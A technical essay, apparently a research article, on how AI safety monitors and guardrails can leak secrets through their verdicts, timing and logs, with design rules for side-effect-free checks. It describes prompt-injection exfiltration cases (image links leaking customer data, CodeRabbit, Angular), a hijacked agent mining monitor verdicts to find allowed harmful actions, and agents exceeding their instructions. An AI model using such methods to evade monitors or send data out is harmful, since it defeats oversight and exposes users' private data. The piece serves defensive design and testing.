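An outbound channel needs fewer conditions than an oracle. The attacker needs no verdict, and one web address can carry the whole secret.

The defenses against repetition therefore help much less. Random verdicts don't affect a request that the check has already sent, and a limit of one request per day still allows the theft. Replacing a stolen password helps only if the operator does it before the attacker uses it. In Chrome, according to Parker, ordinary software rather than the critic restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address the model writes could carry private information.

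### Authenticity and harmlessness

Receivers can follow Marlinspike's doom principle because they verify a message authentication code the same way whatever the message means, whether it is a love letter or a virus.

A developer could attach such a code to an AI system's output to prove that it came from the right model and that nobody has altered it since. But if the model has followed an attacker's hidden instructions, the code is still valid, because the model did produce the harmful output. Whether an output is harmless depends on what it means and what happens when someone uses it. A monitor has to process untrusted content to judge that, whereas an authentication code lets a receiver avoid doing so.

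Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that some policies have no perfect test for harmlessness, which could otherwise take the code's place. In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output and always decides whether to block or pass the output. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both.

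The main theorem assumes that the language model can produce every possible finite text. Under this assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

The proof uses a program that takes any text, searches through prompts and random choices until it finds some that make the model produce that text, and then runs the guard on it. With an exact guard, this procedure would decide the policy. A guard that made only finitely many mistakes would also work, because a programmer could add a list of corrections.

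An algorithm can always check whether text contains a banned phrase, but by a version of Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would ever perform a harmful action. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that a finite blacklist can't cover all the programs with a given dangerous behavior.

### What the theorem means in practice

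Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and an exact guard exists in principle. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can construct the exact guard for every length limit.

The theorem also doesn't tell us how often a guard makes mistakes. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and keeps the rate of blocked permitted outputs as low as desired. It does this by classifying a large enough set of common outputs correctly and blocking everything else. But developers may not know how to find that guard, and a low average error rate is less reassuring when an attacker is looking for the guard's mistakes. The theorem also applies to guards that make random choices. If the policy is undecidable, every randomized guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

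Even where an exact guard exists, it may take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any language model, there is a second model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model. Their proof assumes that some puzzles take a fixed amount of computing to solve. They choose both the second model and the definition of harm, so the proof doesn't show how often real filters face this problem.

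None of these results shows that monitors leak secrets. Even an exact guard could be an oracle, because the output it judges may depend on a secret. But the theorem rules out a general test for harmlessness that a system could run first, as a receiver does with an authentication code.

Amer and colleagues also explain that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions without mistakes if it sees everything a running program tries to do and is able to block any of it. "Send nothing to an address outside this list" is a rule that software can enforce this way, but "write nothing harmful" is not. Operators can therefore close an outbound channel with more certainty than they can recognize harmful text, provided that the software observes every way of sending data.

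### A monitor that alerts only a human

If a monitor only alerts a security analyst and never blocks anything, the attacker sees no verdict but may see the analyst react by suspending the account or calling the customer. Hall and colleagues used similar reactions, such as a request to resend a message, to attack the McEliece encryption system. Their attack needed at most *n* + 2*t* altered messages, where *n* is the length of the encrypted message in bits and *t* is the number of errors the system can correct. With the original design's values of 1,024 and 50, the maximum is 1,124.

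An analyst is a slow oracle and may notice the attack. Finding a PIN by repeatedly halving the possibilities takes 14 questions, and roughly half of them would cause an alert. If every alert led to a suspension, the attacker would lose about seven accounts, and the analyst would have about seven similar cases to compare. If the analyst reviews alerts weeks later and takes no action that the attacker can see, the attacker learns practically nothing.

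Operators shouldn't count on the analyst to notice, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which people who had to approve an agent's commands caught about 17 percent of the dangerous ones early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The alert can also leak data. If it quotes the suspicious output in a chat program that previews links, the program may contact the attacker's server before the analyst reads the message.

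### A block that the model can see

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run with a monitor that reports its verdicts to the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and turns to the user. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, so ending the session after every block would make long tasks impractical.

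An attacker who has taken over the agent through prompt injection can therefore get many verdicts, with explanations. But in the original design, the monitor received little besides the user's messages and the agent's actions. The agent already had both, so the verdicts couldn't reveal new private data to it. They could still reveal the monitor's rules, including any the user had added, which would help the agent find a harmful action the monitor would allow. Such actions exist, since the monitor missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

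Anthropic later gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository is public. This was the main change in an update that reduced missed attacks in adversarial tests from 12 to 7 percent. The monitor's verdicts now depend on more facts, but the agent can often look these up itself, so the added risk of a leak is probably small. The risk would be larger if the monitor compared each action with a private customer list that the agent couldn't open.

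Allowed actions don't count toward the limit of 20 blocks, so it doesn't cap the number of verdicts. The pattern of verdicts over 1,000 actions with at most 20 blocks could carry up to about 138 bits, even without the explanations.

### What carries over

| Lesson from cryptography | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pass-or-fail result can reveal a secret | Yes | The result can depend on the secret, whatever kind of program does the checking |
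| Hiding the error message is not enough | Yes | Missing replies, delays and human reactions can still reveal the verdict |
| Many small answers can add up to a whole secret | In part | Noise, rate limits and new keys can stop slow attacks but not fast ones |
| A receiver can replace a rejected value with a random one | In part | A believable false reply could mislead honest users |
| A receiver can verify a message before processing it | No | A monitor has to process an output to judge whether it is harmless |

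## Rules for building checks without side effects

A monitor has to process an output to judge it, so its designer must limit what the processing can do and what the result can reveal. Past failures in encryption, browsers and AI tools suggest eight rules. In the table, "measured" means researchers have tested the mechanism, and "inferred" means the rule is based on past failures or analogy and has not itself been tested.

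| Rule | A failure behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before anything is fetched, displayed or run | A browser loaded an image before Copilot's software had cleaned the answer | Inferred; the delay is measured in one system |
| Check a frozen copy, without network, write access or credentials | A linter ran with CodeRabbit's production keys | Measured only as part of a larger system |
| Return a few fixed verdicts and keep the reasons in a private log | OpenPGP error messages quoted decrypted bytes | The limit in bits is proved; the rest is inferred |
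| Make time and size independent of the secret | Lucky Thirteen recovered text by timing replies | Time is measured on caches; size is inferred |
| Count and cap queries per secret, and replace probed secrets | An output filter answered over 300,000 queries about each key | Counting is measured on caches; the rest is inferred |
| Prefer tests that don't depend on the secret | Chrome's XSS Auditor revealed the contents of pages | Measured in small tests |
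| Run code only in a disposable sandbox | A test job altered a cache that a trusted Angular job used | Inferred |
| Leave no weaker second path | Old encryption modes undid new ones | Inferred |

### Decide before anything happens

CodeRabbit's AI reviewer correctly flagged a malicious extension, but the linter ran the extension anyway. To prevent this, the software has to hold the complete output as plain text until the monitor has approved or rejected it. Users wait longer as a result, because a chatbot can no longer display its answer while the model is still writing it.

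OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes two ways to run a check on a user's request. A blocking check finishes before the main agent starts, while a parallel check runs alongside it. OpenAI recommends parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. But if the agent can use tools, it may send a web request before a parallel check finishes.

The check and the model can safely run at the same time if nothing leaves the system until both have finished. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement for encrypted conversations in *HE-Guardrail*. They use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a language model on a prompt without decrypting it. A guard ran on a second graphics processor while the model wrote its answer. This added no delay, because writing 200 tokens always took longer than the check, but running Llama Guard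 separately took about 140 gibibytes of extra memory.

Even if the system waits for the check's decision, that decision may be wrong. Waiting also protects only against leaks that occur before the answer is released, and another program may load a link from the answer later.

### Check a frozen copy

The linter at CodeRabbit could read keys it didn't need. A checker should take an input, return a result and do nothing else. If it has no network connection, credentials or permission to change files, an attacker who manipulates it can affect only its verdict. OpenAI similarly recommends giving a reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it.

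The copy has to be frozen because an attacker might otherwise change the output after the check. In the Angular case, Khan argued that an attacker could alter a software update after a maintainer had approved it. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents' tool calls. Just before a call, the paper's software stores each argument, or a reference to a fixed version of a file. Every later step reads only this snapshot, which the agent can't change. The software refuses the call if it can't take a snapshot of something or identify a fixed version of it.

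The operator has to give such a checker everything it needs in advance, including schemas and lists of addresses, and keep these up to date. In tests on eight sets of tasks, PACE reduced agents' usefulness by at most three percentage points. This figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure the effect of freezing alone. The tested version could also restore some calls that one of its checks had blocked, so the paper's strongest guarantees don't fully apply to it.

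A checker that can't contact anyone may still be an oracle, because someone receives its verdict.

### Return few verdicts and keep the reasons private

A monitor that returns only "release" or "hold" can reveal at most one bit per check, provided that nobody can distinguish any other outcome. A crash or timeout should therefore produce an ordinary "hold" with the same message. A separate error message can reveal more. In some OpenPGP programs, it included a decrypted byte.

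The message should also contain nothing from the rejected output. Min and colleagues had to deal with this because their server can't read the guard's encrypted decision and so can't simply discard a bad answer. Instead, it calculates a mixture for each token,

*Z* = *gY* + (1 − *g*)*R*,

where *Y* represents the model's token, *R* represents a token from a fixed refusal, and *g* should be 1 for a safe request and 0 for a harmful one. The encrypted arithmetic is approximate, so *g* may come out as 0.01 instead of 0. In a vocabulary of four tokens, the user might then receive the values (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99). The largest value gives the refusal token, but the 0.01 reveals which token the guard suppressed.

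Min and colleagues hide this remainder by adding random noise, which is strongest when the guard rejects a request. In their example, the values become about (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94), and the suppressed token no longer stands out. They don't measure how much of a rejected answer an attacker could recover with or without the noise. Most monitors can read their own verdicts, so developers can avoid the problem by deleting the rejected answer and sending a fixed refusal.

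The operator still needs to know why an answer was blocked, but the log that records the reasons can leak too. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a demonstration with a tool that checks bank customers' identities. Hidden instructions in web data led the model to write an image address containing a customer's details. A second model flagged the answer and the application blocked it. When a developer opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image and sent the details to the attacker's server.

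PromptArmor reported the flaw in November 2025 through an outside company that screens reports for OpenAI, but the report was rejected. OpenAI reopened it in January 2026 and said a fix was under way. A log viewer should display outputs as plain text and be unable to load anything referenced in them.

### Make time and size independent of the secret

Lucky Thirteen recovered encrypted text from small differences in response time. Language-model services have a similar leak. To save work, they keep the results of processing a prompt in a cache and reuse them for later prompts with the same beginning. If customers share the cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt continues and see whether the reply arrives unusually fast. A fast reply suggests the guess is right, so the cache can leak the same kind of yes-or-no answer as a check, though it isn't one.

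*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes how a service can keep reusing cached results while hiding that it does so. When the service detects probing, it delays the reply to look as if it had processed the whole prompt. The delay is long enough that about 97 percent of uncached replies would have been faster. The service delays every token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the next few arrive in a telltale burst.

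The table gives the median wait for the first token of a reply to a sensitive prompt, using a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Defense | Ordinary first request | During an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 ms | 151 ms |
| Mirage | 150 ms | 418 ms |
| Delay every sensitive request | 417 ms | 416 ms |

For prompts the service treated as public, the wait stayed within 1.5 percent of its usual length. The success rate of one attack on a larger model fell from 92.4 percent to 0.2 percent.

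A small leak remained. A program trained to distinguish cached from uncached replies scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yan and Zhang estimate that each probe can reveal at most about 0.06 bits. At that rate, learning a four-digit PIN would take more than 200 probes. But a program that examined the timing of the whole reply scored up to 0.63 on the larger model, so the leak may be greater there. Their guarantee also assumes, among other things, that the system recognizes when different probes concern the same secret.

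Random delays that imitated recent uncached replies averaged 10 milliseconds instead of 35, but raised the score to 0.67. A monitor's developer has a similar choice, and this result favors holding every verdict until a fixed deadline over adding random delays. The deadline has to allow for the slowest check, so every user waits that long.

A check with several stages needs particular care. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, and reasons at length only if the decision is to block. A longer wait can reveal that the first decision was to block, even if the second stage allows the action. If a monitor had access to private records, this delay could leak information about them.

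Mirage doesn't hide the length of a reply. A developer can give every refusal the same length, but released answers vary in length, and padding them all to the same size would waste bandwidth.

### Count the questions about each secret

A monitor should count the verdicts it returns about each secret, across all sessions, and stop returning them before they can reveal too much. The output filter that revealed private keys had no such limit. Once the count for a secret reaches the limit, the operator replaces the secret and starts a new count.

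Yan and Zhang's system counts the different continuations that someone tries after the same sensitive beginning. By default, the first causes no delay, but a second soon after triggers delays. The count fades with time, so after two quick guesses, the delays stop after about 138 seconds without another guess. Letting the count fade is reasonable for a cache, which soon discards old prompts. But a password may last for months, so a monitor's count shouldn't fade until someone changes the password.

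Mirage also ignores exact repeats. A language-model monitor can't do this if its verdicts are partly random, because an attacker can then learn more by repeating a question.

Mirage keeps a separate count for each signed-in user, so that many doctors consulting one patient's record don't trigger the delays. But an attacker with 50 accounts gets 50 undelayed guesses. Pooling the counts would stop this, though it could let an attacker use up the allowance and lock out honest users.

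The software may not be able to tell which secret a question concerns, especially if the agent has read a whole mailbox. In that case, it can count every verdict against everything the agent has read, which uses up the allowance sooner. Once the allowance for a secret that can't be replaced is gone, the operator has to stop automatic answers or have a person handle them.

### Prefer tests that don't depend on the secret

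Chrome's XSS Auditor leaked data because it compared an attacker's guess with a private page. A list of permitted destinations avoids this comparison because the software can check where a message is going without examining its contents.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) found that such a list stopped every attempt to send a secret out of their test agent. They point out that the list's design guaranteed this result. It blocks every message to an unlisted site, however an attacker rewords the request or disguises the data. It also blocks legitimate messages to unlisted sites, so it suits only operators who can list every legitimate destination in advance. Rahman and Kim didn't measure how often that is possible. Their agent took only one step per test, and its secret was invented.

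A site on the allowlist can still pass data on, as Embrace The Red showed with ChatGPT. A manipulated agent can also choose between a permitted and a forbidden site based on a secret, so each decision to allow or block a request still needs to be counted as a possible leak.

Many operators will also want a language model to look for problems that a list can't catch. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a way to do this without relying on the model for permission. Agent libOS is software that runs agents and controls what they can reach. The operator keeps the list of destinations, and an agent can't declare a site trusted. Actions need permission under fixed rules, and some also need a person's approval. An optional classifier can stop an automatic approval or require human review, but it can't supply a missing permission, and the format for its findings has no general "allow".

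An attacker who fools this classifier still has to get past the fixed rules. In Zhang's main evaluation, the system completed all 33 tasks safely, but the evaluation tested the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of the veto. A veto can also leak data if it depends on private records, so it needs the same limits as any other verdict.

### Run code only in a disposable sandbox

The attacks on CodeRabbit and Angular exploited keys and a shared cache that the submitted code didn't need. A safer test starts a new virtual machine for each submission and deletes it afterwards. The machine holds the code, invented test data and copies of the necessary libraries. It has no secrets, no network connection and no storage that another job will use. Linters and build steps run there too, since they may execute submitted code. A program outside the machine compares the code's answers with the expected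 ones, so the code can't change its own score.

Starting a new machine takes time, and a test that needs a database or web service has to use an imitation of it. A test will fail if the code needs a library the operator hasn't supplied.

Sandboxes can have flaws. The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another. Zhang says that Agent libOS, which lets agents write and run their own tools, doesn't provide the strongest kind of isolation. Code can also pass a test and misbehave later, so passing isn't a reason to give it access to secrets.

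### Leave no weaker second path

Authenticated encryption failed when a program still accepted messages in an older mode. Monitors have a similar weakness when some outputs bypass them. In OpenAI's software for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer, so an agent in the middle could use a tool without either check.

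OpenAI recommends placing a check next to any tool that has side effects. Its developer documentation says its tool checks run every time an agent uses the tool they are attached to.

If a check in OpenAI's Guardrails library can't run, perhaps because a developer misspelled a model's name, the application by default continues as if the check had found nothing. A strict mode raises an error instead. The default keeps the product running, but an attacker who can make the check fail can get past it. For security work, OpenAI advises developers to deny the action if a review times out, though any fault in the monitor can then stop the product.

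The operator also has to find every program that displays, loads or runs an output, including log viewers and chat previews. Any new feature can make this list incomplete.

### One answer, stage by stage

Suppose an engineer asks a company's assistant to repair a program that imports orders. The assistant reads a support ticket that contains a customer's phone number and an attacker's hidden instructions. Following those instructions, it answers with a link whose address contains the phone number, a JSON settings file that names a schema on the attacker's site, and a code change that sends passwords to that site. A monitor built according to the eight rules would handle this answer as follows.

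1. The software holds the answer as plain text and makes a frozen copy. The engineer sees only a progress message.
2. A small program finds every web address in the copy and compares it with a local list of exact addresses. The link and the schema address aren't on the list, so this stage fails. The program hasn't contacted either site or looked up its name.
3. A validator compares the JSON file with a schema that the company stored in advance, ignoring the address in the file. The settings have the right structure, so this stage passes.
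4. A new sandbox builds and tests the changed program with invented orders. The program imports them correctly, but it also tries to contact the attacker's site. It has no network connection and no passwords to send. The sandbox records the attempt, and this stage fails.
5. A language model without tools reads the copy. It can ask for human review but can't overrule the earlier failures.
6. The monitor combines the results into "release" or "hold". It reports the verdict 60 seconds after the start, whichever stage failed, and adds one to the count for the ticket's contents.
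7. The software deletes the held answer from the engineer's session and displays a fixed message. An analyst can read the reasons and the frozen copy in a plain-text log.

If the monitor had released the answer, the engineer would have received the exact copy it had checked. Someone would still have to review the code before the company used it.

Separate verdicts for the link, the file and the code would help the engineer more, but they would create eight possible outcomes and could reveal up to three bits per answer instead of one. The 60-second wait applies to harmless answers too, and an answer with a useful link to a new page would fail until the company added the address to its list.

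### Changing only the secret

A tester can test such a monitor for noninterference by running it twice with the same attacker material, changing only an invented secret, and comparing everything an outsider could see. In the example, the tester would change the customer's phone number and compare the network traffic, the verdict, the length and timing of the message, and any changes to shared storage.

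Li and colleagues express the standard for an agent's outgoing data mathematically. In simplified form, for any two secrets *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub>,

*d*(*E*(*s*<sub>0</sub>), *E*(*s*<sub>1</sub>)) ≤ *δ*,

where *E*(*s*) is the probability distribution of everything the system sends out when the secret is *s*. The distance *d* measures how well an observer could tell the two distributions apart, and *δ* is the largest difference the tester will accept. The condition has to hold whatever material the attacker supplies. Because the comparison uses the raw bytes, the tester doesn't have to recognize the secret. A coded or paraphrased secret would also make the outgoing data differ. Li and colleagues use this as a yardstick and don't claim that PACE meets it.

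The tester should make the comparison in two ways. Keeping the AI system's output fixed shows whether the monitor itself depends on the secret. Letting the AI system write a new output each time also shows whether the monitor reveals the secret indirectly. A monitor can pass the first test and fail the second if a manipulated assistant includes a forbidden link only when the phone number is even.

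Some dependence may be unavoidable. *AgentSecBench* (2026) defines a version of noninterference for agents that permits specified leaks. For the example monitor, a tester might permit the one-bit verdict, count it against the allowance, and require everything else to match.

Random variation makes the comparison harder. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) points out that two runs can differ because of technical settings unrelated to the case being tested, such as the random seed a program uses to organize its data. If the system is deterministic, the tester can fix these settings, and then even one remaining difference proves a leak. Otherwise, the tester has to repeat the runs and compare how often each result occurs. At the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between block rates of 50 and 60 percent takes about 390 runs with each secret, and a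 smaller difference takes many more.

Failed runs count as well, because an outsider may notice a failure. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that disclose private data, the test software could read the proposed tool call in only 109 of 120 responses. The study reports the other 11 as missing. If failures were more common with one secret than another, leaving them out of a two-run test could hide a leak.

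That study also shows how to test safely. Its software captured each tool call before it ran, so no data left the computer. This method measures what the agent tries to send, but not what the monitor's own programs send. To measure both, a tester can run the whole system on a closed network with an imitation of the attacker's server.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a monitor is safe. As Li and colleagues note, a limited number of runs can't establish the property for every possible input, and an attacker will look for the inputs that the tester missed.

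### Dead links, delays and missing feedback

A check without network access can't find dead links, but an operator can visit every approved address on a fixed schedule, such as once a night, and remove those that no longer work. These visits don't depend on any conversation, so they reveal nothing about one. A page may still disappear between visits, and a general assistant may need more addresses than the operator can visit each night. For an unlisted address, the software can show a warning instead, as OpenAI's does.

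The rules also slow people down, but the alternative is often to have a person approve each action. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accepted 93 percent of approval requests. Claude Code's automatic monitor became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026 and, according to Anthropic, uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call.

However, reducing interruptions can also let more unauthorized actions through. The monitor's quick first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the second stage removed most of these false alarms, but it also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6 to 17 percent in a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

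Operators don't need to apply the most demanding rules everywhere. If neither a check nor the output it reads depends on a secret, the check's running time can't reveal one, so the check doesn't need a fixed deadline. For example, a validator for public settings files could report as soon as it finishes.

The objection about feedback is harder to answer, because explanations make agents more useful. Anthropic's monitor returns explanations, so an agent usually needs only one more attempt after a mistaken block. A monitor that compares outputs with private data should still return only a fixed code, even though the agent may then need several attempts to correct a simple mistake.
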